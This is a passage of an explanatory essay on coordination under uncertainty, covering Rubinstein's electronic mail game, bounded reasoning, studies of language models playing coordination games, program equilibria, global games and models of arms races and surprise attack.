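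In other cases, a tiny chance that player 2 is irrational is enough for the players to coordinate on B. Takamiya and Tanaka construct a chain of types in which each rational player waits for a certain number of messages before choosing B, and is unsure which of two neighbouring numbers the other is waiting for. At the bottom of the chain is an irrational player 2 who always chooses B. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, every rational player must believe there is at least a 34% chance that the other is the type that waits for fewer messages. If nobody waits to have sent more than five messages, the chance that player 2 is irrational can be as low as about one in 900 under their formula. The players then both choose B in state b at least 91% of the time.

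In the first example, player 1 is almost sure how player 2 will behave. In the second, both players are almost always rational, but each is quite unsure how much reassurance the other wants. Their rationality has a prior probability of 99.9%, yet it isn't even common 0.7-belief. Doubt about who is rational spreads up the chain of types just as doubt about the state spreads up the message counts in Rubinstein's game, but here it helps the players.

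The size of the loss matters too. If L is less than about three times M and messages are rarely lost, a longer chain can make the necessary chance of irrationality arbitrarily small. If L is ten times M, this construction needs at least a 78% chance of irrationality, however long the chain. Lederman's generals face a catastrophic defeat if they attack alone, so a slight suspicion that the other is a fanatic may do less to make them attack than it would for two people risking a few dollars.

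### Players who lose count

Rubinstein suspected that people don't reason by mathematical induction. In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) models this as "rough induction", in which players can't carry out every step because they can't tell some message counts apart.

Suppose player 1's screen can't show the number 18. It stays at 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19. Take M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, and suppose player 2 chooses B once his own count reaches 17. When player 1 sees 17, there are four possibilities:

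| Messages player 1 has sent | Messages player 2 has sent | Probability | Player 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 0.254 | A |
| 17 | 17 | 0.251 | B |
| 18 | 17 | 0.249 | B |
| 18 | 18 | 0.246 | B |

She can be about 75% sure that player 2 will choose B, which is more than the two-thirds she needs. So she chooses B, and player 2 can rely on her to do so. The faulty screen creates an equilibrium in which both players switch to B at 17.

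Everyone in this example still maximizes their expected payoff, and this can be common knowledge. Two perfect reasoners could therefore coordinate if both knew about the faulty screen. Repairing the screen would make them worse off, because Rubinstein's induction would apply again.

The fault also affects a player whose own screen is clear. A player who sees 40 can choose B because the induction broke down at 17, whereas she would choose A with the same number in Rubinstein's game. Dulleck shows that the players don't need to know where the confusion will occur. If player 1 becomes more likely to lose track as the numbers grow, and stays confused for long enough when she does, both players choose B beyond some point. They can also coordinate on B if they count in different units, for example if one notices every second message and the other every fourth.

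Dulleck doesn't claim that these limitations are especially intuitive, or that the e-mail game is a realistic picture of communication. The model does fit the way people treat large numbers, since hardly anyone would act differently on 1,389 messages than on 1,394. But it is hard to turn into advice. Two people might agree to treat every count above five as "plenty", but a player who checked the exact number and saw six would still have the usual reason to hold back. The rule is safe only if neither player can look, or if each is confident that the other won't.

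### Players who stop thinking

Players may also be limited in how far they can reason about each other. In level-k models, a level-0 player acts without thinking about the other side, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on. Each player believes the others reason less deeply, because no one can work out what a deeper thinker would do.

Limited depth of reasoning doesn't by itself guarantee that some number of messages will be enough for everyone to attack. Suppose level-0 players always choose B, and everyone else believes that the other player is exactly one level below them. With M = 1, L = 2 and rare losses, a level-1 player chooses B after one message. Player 1 at level 2 waits for two, since the other player may not have received the first. The number needed keeps rising with the level, although not at every step, so each player will attack after enough messages, but no number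 is enough for players at every level.

Strzalecki shows that this changes under fairly general assumptions about what players believe. Suppose every player thinks that at least 70% of the others will choose B once their computers have sent three messages. A player whose computer has sent four knows that the other's has sent at least three, and so can be at least 70% sure that the other will choose B. That is above two-thirds, so this player chooses B too. Even players who can reason through any number of steps do this, because they expect to meet others who reason through only a few.

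The same argument applies to players with no limit on their reasoning, as long as there aren't too many of them. Such a player can coordinate with a stranger, who probably reasons less thoroughly. Coordination fails when two players know each other to be unlimited, because neither can count on the other to stop reasoning early.

Kneeland reports that limited depth of reasoning also accounts for the main findings in games like Heinemann and colleagues', including the use of thresholds and the difference between public and private information. The usual equilibrium theory gets that difference wrong. Lederman regards the success of such models as suggestive evidence that people lack common belief in rationality. But in Lederman's own model, players can reason through every level and just aren't sure that the other player is rational.

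Strzalecki suggests that limited depth of reasoning may best describe how people play a game for the first time, and that equilibrium becomes more relevant as they repeat it. This suggestion fits Camerer's results better than the idea that people can't do induction at all, because subjects who never worked out the induction increasingly behaved as if they had.

### Is it a handicap to be known as rational?

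If ordinary people do better than perfect reasoners, perhaps theorists have overstated the importance of common knowledge. Some critics argue that people never have it, since the slightest doubt destroys it, and that they evidently manage without it. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people don't even have an approximation of it, and that they coordinate largely by relying on how others have acted in similar situations.

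The critics add that common knowledge of rationality can do harm. Suppose two people each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets a $10 bonus unless they tie. If they expect to tie at any amount above zero, either would do better by naming a dollar less. If both follow this reasoning to the end, and each expects the other to, they both name zero. If each is instead unsure how far the other will take it, they may name fairly high numbers and both leave with money. Similarly, shops that are unsure how low their competitors will go may cut their prices only slightly.

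One reply is that the critics are answering a different question, since the computer scientists Halpern and Moses wanted a guarantee. Another is that common p-belief, which doesn't require certainty, can be enough.

I defend the ordinary players, and the objection that worries me most is that their success depends on not knowing each other too well. Suppose player 1 knows that player 2 will choose B once he has sent five messages. With M = 1 and L = 2, her best reply is to wait until she has sent six, for the usual reason. Once he learns this, he should wait for six as well, and she should then wait for seven. Camerer's subjects, who demanded more messages as they repeated the game, may have been adjusting to each other in a similar way.

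In Rubinstein's game, two perfect reasoners who know each other to be such do worse than two ordinary people. With ε = 0.01, two people who both choose B after sending five messages earn about 0.90 and 0.91 on average in state b, while the perfect reasoners earn nothing. The perfect reasoners do worse because each is certain that the other will follow the argument to its end, and because the system keeps sending confirmations. A perfect reasoner who knew that the other player would switch to B after sending five messages could do at least as well as anybody in the same position, so the ability to reason does not cause the loss by itself. With a single unconfirmed message, the perfect reasoners could do better than the two ordinary people.

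Whether it is a mistake to attack after 17 messages therefore depends on who is on the other hill. A player with good reason to think that most people would attack is right to attack, while someone facing Camerer's subjects late in the experiment would be right to hold back. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, defends the e-mail game as a useful guide to how people coordinate under uncertainty and lists bank runs and currency crises among its possible applications. Takamiya and Tanaka see no conflict between this view and their own result, since Rubinstein's prediction may well be correct where players can largely take one another's rationality for granted. Professional currency traders who deal with each other every day seem more likely to be able to do this than two strangers playing the game for the first time.

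## Can predicting the other side replace hearing from it?

Lederman's general North attacks because North predicts that any sensible person would attack after three messages. The prediction is useful only because North also knows that South has received three. In the coordinated attack problem and the electronic mail game, two parties can predict perfectly how the other would react to any message and still fail to coordinate, because neither can be sure which messages the other has received.

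### A strategy and what goes into it

A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing a player might observe. Halpern uses the term "local state" for all the information an agent has access to. A poker player's local state might include her cards, the bets so far and whatever she knows about the other players' strategies. Even if she knew how an opponent would play every possible hand, she wouldn't know which hand he was holding.

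Knowing how the other side responds to messages doesn't reveal which messages it has received. The proofs that the generals can never attack together hold even if both know the whole protocol in advance. Likewise, in any equilibrium of the electronic mail game, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's actual strategy. Suppose each player's screen shows how many messages their computer has sent, and player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose A if his screen shows zero and B otherwise. If her own screen shows 1 and each message has a probability ε = 0.01 of being lost, there is a 50.25% chance that his shows zero. A perfect simulation of him would only reproduce the rule she already knows, so she still couldn't tell which action he will choose.

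### What perfect predictors can earn without a message

Suppose the players cannot send e-mail. Player 1 sees whether the state is a or b and player 2 does not, but each can predict the other's strategy perfectly. With Rubinstein's payoffs, neither player can expect more than (1 − π)M.

Player 2 has the same information in both states, so he must do the same thing in both. If he always chooses A, each player earns at most M in state a and 0 in state b, an average of at most (1 − π)M. If he always chooses B, each earns at most 0 in state a and M in state b, an average of at most πM. Since π is below 1/2, (1 − π)M is the larger figure. If he chooses at random, the highest average they can earn is between these two figures.

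With π = 0.3, the limit is 0.7M, while players with common knowledge of the state could earn M. Player 2 may know that player 1 would like to choose A in state a and B in state b, but to simulate her he has to supply the state, which he doesn't know.

A single unconfirmed e-mail does far better than perfect prediction alone. With M = 1, L = 2 and a 1% chance that the message is lost (ε = 0.01), player 1's expected payoff is 0.991 and player 2's is 0.997. The e-mail therefore recovers nearly all of the 0.3 that perfect prediction misses. That shortfall equals πM, so prediction alone does almost as well when state b is very rare, unless joint action in that state is worth much more than usual.

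### Agreeing on what a signal means

Prediction is more useful for choosing among equilibria. Even the game with a single e-mail has one equilibrium in which the players act on the e-mail and another in which they ignore it. Players who can't discuss this beforehand have to guess which equilibrium the other expects, but they can base the guess entirely on things they both know.

People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. When asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, they tend to say 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 language models with people on such problems. When told to coordinate, the paper's main group of models were competitive with people on questions from an experiment in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better on questions from Nottingham. Models from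 the same family matched each other more often than models from different families.

More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Choosing the first option works only if the other player's list is in the same order.

A game called Cat & Dog adds a private observation. Alice sees whether an animal behind a wall is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Together they gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without reducing their payoff, but they have never agreed on what it means. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers their payoff for a correct guess to 5. Either of them can also end the game for a small reward.

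Suppose Bob guesses based on what he thinks the light means. If Alice believes he reads it as she does with probability q, signalling is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that pairs of different models generally scored well below the guaranteed 5. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro saw no real reason to prefer either meaning, then settled on "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "dog" as the natural reading. When the researchers instructed both players to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall.

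The light in this game is a perfect channel, but Alice and Bob have no plan for using it. Their problem differs from that of the generals, who can have any plan they like but no reliable channel.

### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model ought to be able to predict each other easily. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models in about 53,000 games. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were hosted by their developers, and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Independent copies of a model played each game once, without communicating. The researchers told each copy only that the other players were running the same model.

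The copies played seven kinds of scored two-player game, with two to ten actions per player. In some, such as the coordination game, they had to choose the same action, and in anti-coordination games they had to choose different ones. The prisoner's dilemma tested whether they would cooperate even though each would gain by defecting.

A score of 1 meant the best possible joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the least rewarding symmetric equilibrium. That baseline is low, because two players can score above it just by playing a different equilibrium. In the paper's opening example, two copies reach one equilibrium by both choosing A and earn 3 and 2, whereas in the equilibrium where they randomize independently they would have earned 1.2 each.

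Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven. It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and battle of the sexes, in which the players want to match but prefer different outcomes. Most of the open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Several open-weight models did badly when the copies had to make different choices. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, close to the worst possible result. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in battle of the sexes. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that the copies reason alike and have nothing to break the tie, so they tend to make the same choice.

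This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so a copy could have used its number to choose a role. Two identical programs can take different actions if both follow the rule "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second". But each program has to choose a rule for both players, not just its own action.

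The researchers also tested the open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions to choose from, every model scored above zero in a game where each team had to reach a target number. With three actions, most models scored below zero in nearly every game.

Every model in the study knew that it was playing a copy, so the scores don't show whether knowing this helped. Hayler and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge in Cat & Dog and found that it made things worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. When it knew that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. The models seem to have assumed that a copy would find the same convention natural, but they had no consistent convention of their own.

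Even a perfect score in the August study would not affect the limit of (1 − π)M, because both players in those games saw the whole payoff table and neither had relevant information that the other lacked. The study measures how well copies choose strategies for a situation they both know.

### Agents that read each other's code

Reading the other side's source code is a stronger form of prediction. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then chooses an action. For the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea appears in works by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein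 in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004.

Requiring an exact match is fragile because a program that behaves identically but has slightly different code would not qualify. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that cooperate outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulate the other program and act on the result. If two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. In the simplest version, each program copies the action its simulation produces, so cooperation passes back up the chain.

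Programs that can read each other's code could do much better in the e-mail game, though reading code would not reveal the state. Morris and Shin traced the failure there partly to players deciding after the messages have gone out, and these programs can commit beforehand. Suppose player 1's program chooses B whenever the state is b, and player 2's chooses B after receiving at least one message. Each also checks the other's code before the game starts and always chooses A if the other program doesn't match this description.

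The programs take the place of the commander in Morris and Shin's story. With π = 0.3, M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the players' expected payoffs are again 0.991 and 0.997, even with the endless confirmations running. Player 1 would like to back out whenever no reply comes. But if she submitted a program that did so, player 2's program would always choose A, and player 1's expected payoff would be at most 0.7.

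The two programs still need the message. Without it, they could earn at most 0.7, because player 2 can read the instruction "if the state is b, choose B" in player 1's code but can't learn the state from it. Even with the message, player 1 acts alone 1% of the time when the state is b. The programs also need to have read each other's code already. If they have to send it over the same lossy channel, that adds another private observation, whether the code arrived.

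### Disclosing private information on conditions

When players have private information, a program may need the other player's information, as well as the other player's program, to predict what the other side will do. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to this case. Each program can choose both how to act and whether to disclose its player's private information based on the other side's program.

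They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes how to divide it but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little and they go to war.

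Conditional disclosure lets country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1's program commits country 1 to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible set of payoffs can then arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure while the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that condition, where an outcome is efficient if no player could do better without making another worse off.

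This is probably the best answer to the problem of players who are unwilling to share what they know. But player 1 in the e-mail game is willing to tell player 2 the state. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model assumes that whatever a player discloses always reaches the other, which a lossy channel does not guarantee.

Sharing code can also reveal private information it contains. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report back only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If the agents are far apart, the report from the box can also get lost. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more basic concern that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

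### When one side can infer what the other has seen

The limit of (1 − π)M assumes that player 2 learns nothing about the state. If he can see something related to the state, he can partly infer what player 1 has seen without a message.

Suppose player 2 has a sensor that shows the correct state with the same accuracy in both states. Player 1 chooses A in state a and B in state b, and player 2 does whatever the sensor indicates. With π = 0.3, M = 1 and L = 2, they can expect the following:

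| Accuracy of the sensor | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the sensor is less than 87.5% accurate, player 2 does better to ignore it and always choose A, which puts both players back at 0.7. Above that level, the sensor helps both players. A 99% accurate sensor is still slightly less useful than an e-mail that arrives 99% of the time, because a lost e-mail causes trouble only in state b, while the sensor can also mislead player 2 in state a.

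If the sensor is 100% accurate, player 2 can see for himself what player 1 has seen, so he is no longer predicting it. If it is any less accurate, player 1 sometimes acts alone, so generals who insist on a guarantee could not use it.

Inferring whether a message arrived is harder. If messengers get lost mainly in storms and both generals can see the sky, each can reasonably guess what the other has received. But if losses are unrelated to anything the generals can see, they have nothing to base a guess on.

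Observations can also be very closely related without helping much. In the e-mail game, the numbers on the two screens never differ by more than one, but the players need to know whether the last message arrived.

### Reading the other side's memory

Source code is usually fixed before the agents separate, but their memories change with everything they see afterwards. Suppose two copies of a program share all their memories until noon, when they move to different hills. At one o'clock, the copy on the north hill sees that the enemy is unprepared. The copy on the south hill can work out exactly what it would do if it saw the same thing, but it cannot tell from the shared memories that the north copy has seen it.

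The south copy could read the north copy's current memory to find out what it observed, but this is communication even if the north copy never writes a message. Information about the private observation still has to travel from one hill to the other, and on a lossy link the read can fail. Even if it succeeds, the north copy can't be sure that it did.

The impossibility proof therefore applies to successful readings just as it does to delivered messages. Two programs on the same computer might be able to read each other's memory with no chance of failure. If both knew this, they could coordinate, but only because they would then have a reliable channel.

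## Does doubt push the two sides toward attack or toward inaction?

Doubt pushes each side toward whichever action is safer when it doesn't know what the other will do. For the two generals, that means staying in camp, so doubt keeps them from attacking. Doubt can also lead to an attack when waiting is the more dangerous choice.

### When the risky step is standing down

Suppose two neighbouring countries have mobilized because of a rebellion on their shared border. Country 1 learns whether the rebellion is continuing (state a) or has ended (state b). If it has ended, the two countries' computers exchange the same automatic e-mails as in Rubinstein's game. Action A is now "keep forces ready" and action B is "stand down". In state b, both countries gain M if they stand down together, but a country that stands down alone loses L because the other's army is still at the border.

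Only the names differ from Rubinstein's game, so his proof still applies. If L is greater than M, both armies stay mobilized no matter how many messages arrive, even though both governments know the rebellion is over.

The proof fails if a country that stands down alone loses less than (1 − ε)M, perhaps because its troops could return within a day. One message is then enough for both countries to stand down. Keeping both armies ready is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one in which country 1 stays ready during the rebellion.

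### Striking or waiting

Neither country in that game can attack. Suppose they now choose between striking and waiting, with these payoffs (country 1's first):

| | 2 waits | 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **1 waits** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **1 strikes** | 2, −5 | −1, −1 |

Both countries like peace best. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to strike. If country 1 thinks country 2 will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 3q − 5(1 − q) and striking is worth 2q − (1 − q). Waiting is better only if q is above 80%.

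Now suppose a country that waits while the other strikes loses only 1.5, perhaps because it keeps its missiles in hardened silos. Waiting is then better whenever q is above one third.

The risk-dominant action is the better one when the other country is equally likely to strike or wait. At those odds, striking is worth 0.5 in both versions, while waiting is worth −1 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Striking is therefore risk-dominant in the first version, and waiting is in the second. The versions differ in how much a country loses if it waits and the other strikes, while the value of peace and the reward for a surprise attack stay the same. The risk-dominant action switches from waiting to striking when that loss reaches 2.

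### Two people with guns

Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether fear alone could drive two rational sides into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), where Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because she thinks he expects her to.

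Schelling's first model gives little support to this spiral. Each side has a known probability of attacking by mistake, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, a policy of waiting is worth 0.64 and a deliberate attack only 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

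The risk of mistakes therefore either leaves both sides' plans unchanged or makes war certain. If both sides know that this risk is too small to justify a strike by itself, fear of the other's fear gives neither side any more reason to strike. In the harsher version of the strike-or-wait game, both countries can keep waiting as long as each knows that the other's chance of striking by mistake is below 20%.

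Fear can build up gradually if the two people are nervous, since each becomes more likely to shoot as the other does. Schelling found that a similar process can occur between rational opponents with imperfect warning systems. A country can set its system to miss fewer real attacks, but it will then react to more false alarms, perhaps by launching its missiles after mistaking a flock of seagulls for an attack. That makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which then has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Depending on the details, the two systems either settle at some level of sensitivity or keep getting more sensitive.

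Even if they settle down, both countries would be better off with less sensitive systems. An agreement to make them less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because neither country can see how much evidence the other's commanders will demand before launching. Schelling suggests that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

### How reassurance can start a war

Schelling's first model assumes that both sides know the risk of a mistaken attack. Private observations can make a small risk much more dangerous.

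In the harsher version of the strike-or-wait game, suppose there is a 5% chance that country 1's government is hostile and will strike whatever happens. If the countries can't send messages, country 2 can be 95% sure that country 1 will wait. It only needs to be 80% sure, so it can wait too.

Now suppose that if country 1 is peaceful, its computer sends an e-mail saying so, and the usual endless confirmations follow. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. If country 2 receives nothing, it thinks there is an 84% chance that country 1 is hostile, and strikes. If a peaceful country 1 gets no reply to its first message, it thinks there is a 50.25% chance that the message was lost and that country 2 will strike, so it strikes too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so two peaceful countries attack each other however many assurances they have exchanged. Morris and Shin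 show that this kind of unravelling can start from an arbitrarily small chance of the bad state, provided that messages are reliable enough.

A single unconfirmed assurance would have been safe, since country 1 would be 99% sure that it had arrived. Endless confirmations can also be harmless in the version where a country that waits by mistake loses only 1.5. A peaceful country 1 that gets no reply still thinks there is a 49.75% chance that its message arrived, and a one-third chance is enough to justify waiting. So it can wait, and country 2 can wait after receiving one message. They then avoid war 99% of the time if country 1 is peaceful, but there is also an equilibrium in which both always strike.

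### Small errors about the payoffs

The same unravelling can happen without any messages. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. It shows that in games with two players and two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero.

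*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the argument with an investment game. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 otherwise. If both knew θ exactly, they would invest when it was above 1 and stay out when it was below 0. Between 0 and 1, they could coordinate on either action.

Now suppose that each player sees a slightly different figure for θ, and that θ could lie anywhere. A player who sees 0 thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a lower figure or a higher one. Anyone who sees a lower figure stays out, so investing is worth at most −0.5 to this player, who also stays out. Players who see figures slightly above 0 then stay out too, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher figures. Similar reasoning starting from 1 leads players to invest at successively lower figures. The two lines of reasoning meet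 at 0.5, where an even chance that the other will invest makes investing worth 0.

So if θ is 0.4 and both players know it to within a thousandth, both stay out, although each would gain 0.4 if both invested. If θ is 0.6, both invest. Doubt discourages investment in the first case and encourages it in the second, because investing is risk-dominant only above 0.5.

People do not always behave this way. *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) reports an experiment on a related game in which subjects could pay for more precise private signals. As the signals became more precise, subjects moved towards the choice that was best for everyone instead of the risk-dominant one. The theory may therefore predict too much conflict among people who are almost certain of the facts.

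### An arms race that neither side wants

Van Damme and Carlsson's players have almost the same information about the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two countries whose private reasons for building weapons are unrelated. Each country knows how large the financial or political drawbacks of building are for itself, but knows only the range they might fall in for the other. A few countries face such small drawbacks that they will build whatever they expect the other to do.

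Suppose the cost of building is spread evenly between 0 and 10. A country that doesn't build loses 12 if the other does, and a country that builds alone gains 0.1 before paying its cost. A country with a cost below 0.1 will always build, but only 1% of countries have a cost that low.

A 1% risk that the other country will build makes building worthwhile for any country with a cost below about 0.22. That raises the share of countries that build to 2.2%, which makes building worthwhile up to a cost of 0.36. The share rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and keeps rising until every country builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that in the only equilibrium, an arms race occurs with probability one.

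This breaks the rule about risk dominance. If both countries have a cost of 9, not building is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is equally likely to build or not. Each still builds, because it doesn't know the other's cost and can't rule out that the other is less reluctant. Baliga and Sjöström say that risk dominance plays no role in their model.

The contagion also depends on how costs are distributed across countries. Suppose 1% of countries always build and all the others have a cost of 5. The others would build only if they thought their opponent had more than about a 41% chance of building. If none of them build, that chance is only 1%, so peace is possible. The contagion could also stop if everyone knew the cost of one of the two countries.

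Talking can help, even when any country can lie at no cost. Suppose that each country publicly calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding. There is then an equilibrium with three groups of countries, and these are the groups under the original costs:

| Cost of building | Share of countries | Message | If both say "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | 15% | Dove | Builds |
| About 1.5 to 2.05 | 5% | Hawk | Does not arise |
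| Above about 2.05 | 80% | Dove | Does not build |

If both countries say "hawk", neither builds, but if one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. The most aggressive countries call themselves doves because they want their opponent to stay unarmed. Moderately aggressive countries call themselves hawks because they care most about matching what the other does, and a hawkish message removes any doubt about what the other will do.

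Without the moderately aggressive countries in between, the fear can no longer spread from the most aggressive countries to the peaceful ones. In this example, neither country builds about 63% of the time, and both build about 12% of the time. In the remaining quarter, one country builds alone after calling itself a dove. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to Hitler signing a naval accord with Britain in 1935. As the share of countries that always build shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of an arms race.

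This result requires both messages to arrive. The equilibrium is also only one of several, and in another the countries ignore what they hear and both build. The model supports talking as a remedy for doubt about motives, but it doesn't show that talking would work as well over a lossy channel.

### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

In the games so far, each side decides only once. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, they receive its benefits and the game continues. Once either attacks, the game ends, and each group gets a fixed payoff that depends on whether it attacked by surprise, was attacked by surprise or attacked at the same time as the other.

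If both groups know the value of peace exactly, peace can last as long as permanent peace is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. Suppose instead that the value varies a little from period to period and each group estimates it with a small private error. Peace can then survive only if it is risk-dominant in a single game where mutual waiting earns the value of permanent peace. With equally strong groups, this means that

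value of peace − value of striking first > value of striking together − value of being struck first.

The left side is larger when a group is less tempted to attack a peaceful opponent. The right side measures how much the group would gain by striking if it expected an attack. In the strike-or-wait game, the left side is 1. In the harsher version the right side is 4, so peace collapses. In the milder version it is 0.5, so peace can survive.

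More weapons make every kind of war worse, which ought to deter both groups. But they may be most harmful to a group that is caught by surprise. Here is an illustration in which permanent peace is worth 3:

| Weapons on both sides | Strike first | Strike together | Struck first | Can peace last if both know its exact value? | Can it last with small private errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 2 | −1 | −1.5 | Yes | Yes |
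| More | 1.5 | −2 | −6 | Yes | No |
| Enough to destroy both | −19 | −20 | −20.5 | Yes | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this pattern to explain why nuclear weapons may have prevented direct fighting in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The explanation is plausible, but these two examples are weak evidence for it because the model can fit many patterns, depending on how quickly the damage from war grows with the number of weapons.

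They also find that peace can be easier to keep when one group is much stronger. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker group must keep enough weapons to deter an attack. A promise to send peacekeepers later can also help, by making it less disastrous to be caught by surprise. If both groups knew the exact value of peace, a delayed intervention would instead make war more tempting by cutting short the losses from fighting.

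Because the game is repeated, patience also matters. Suppose each period of peace is worth 0.3 and a group values each period 90% as much as the one before. Permanent peace is then worth 3. If the group instead values each period 96% as much, permanent peace is worth 7.5, which makes peace risk-dominant even in the harsher version of the strike-or-wait game if the payoffs from war are unchanged. But attacking immediately is still an equilibrium, so patience makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

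### When one side backs down

In all these models, each side is more inclined to attack if it expects the other to attack. The opposite is true in the game of chicken. For example, if two countries want the same territory but neither thinks it is worth a war, each wants to send soldiers only if the other stays away. A side that fears aggression backs down, which encourages the other to be more aggressive, so doubt can push the two sides in opposite directions.

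*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) covers both kinds of conflict. In chicken, the risk-dominant outcome is for the more hostile side to attack and the other to yield. Van Damme and Carlsson's result requires each side to be almost certain of the other's payoffs, which Baliga and Sjöström consider implausible in many conflicts. They allow much larger uncertainty and find that reassurance can spread just as fear does. A side that may be facing a committed pacifist has more reason to stay peaceful, which gives its opponent more reason to do the same.

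For example, suppose a quarter of countries always attack, a quarter never do, and the rest want to match their opponent. If hostility is evenly spread and independent between countries, the more hostile half of the middle group attacks and the other half waits. Fear of being attacked doubles the share that attacks from a quarter to a half, but the chance of facing a country that never attacks keeps the rest of the middle group from attacking too.

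Whether a conflict works like the game of chicken depends partly on military technology. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that aggression encourages aggression when the losses from fighting are small and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the other side back down.

The effect of doubt is also harder to predict when the sides have more than two options, such as withdrawing only some of their troops. Morris and Shin explain in their survey of global games that the outcome can then depend on the exact pattern of the players' errors, so knowing the payoffs may not be enough to predict it.

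*Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) points out that the standard models also assume players can't see each other's actions. A country that can watch the other's troops leave the border has less need for an e-mail saying they have left. But if it relies on a satellite, the other country may not know whether the sky was clear enough for the troops to be seen leaving.

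## What do military units do when they lose contact with command?

A submarine that loses contact with headquarters has an easier problem than rival countries, which have to worry about each other's aims as well as about lost messages. The captain and headquarters both want the submarine to do its duty if war has broken out and to do nothing if it hasn't. The captain doesn't have to wonder whether headquarters will back out, so the endless chain of doubts in the coordinated attack problem never starts. The captain only needs to know what has happened and what headquarters would want done about it.

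Silence can also help to answer the first question, because war is a common cause of it, since an enemy is likely to aim at headquarters and its transmitters. In the generals' story, by contrast, a messenger may get lost whether or not the attack is a good idea, so his failure to appear is no evidence of the enemy's strength.

### How much silence reveals

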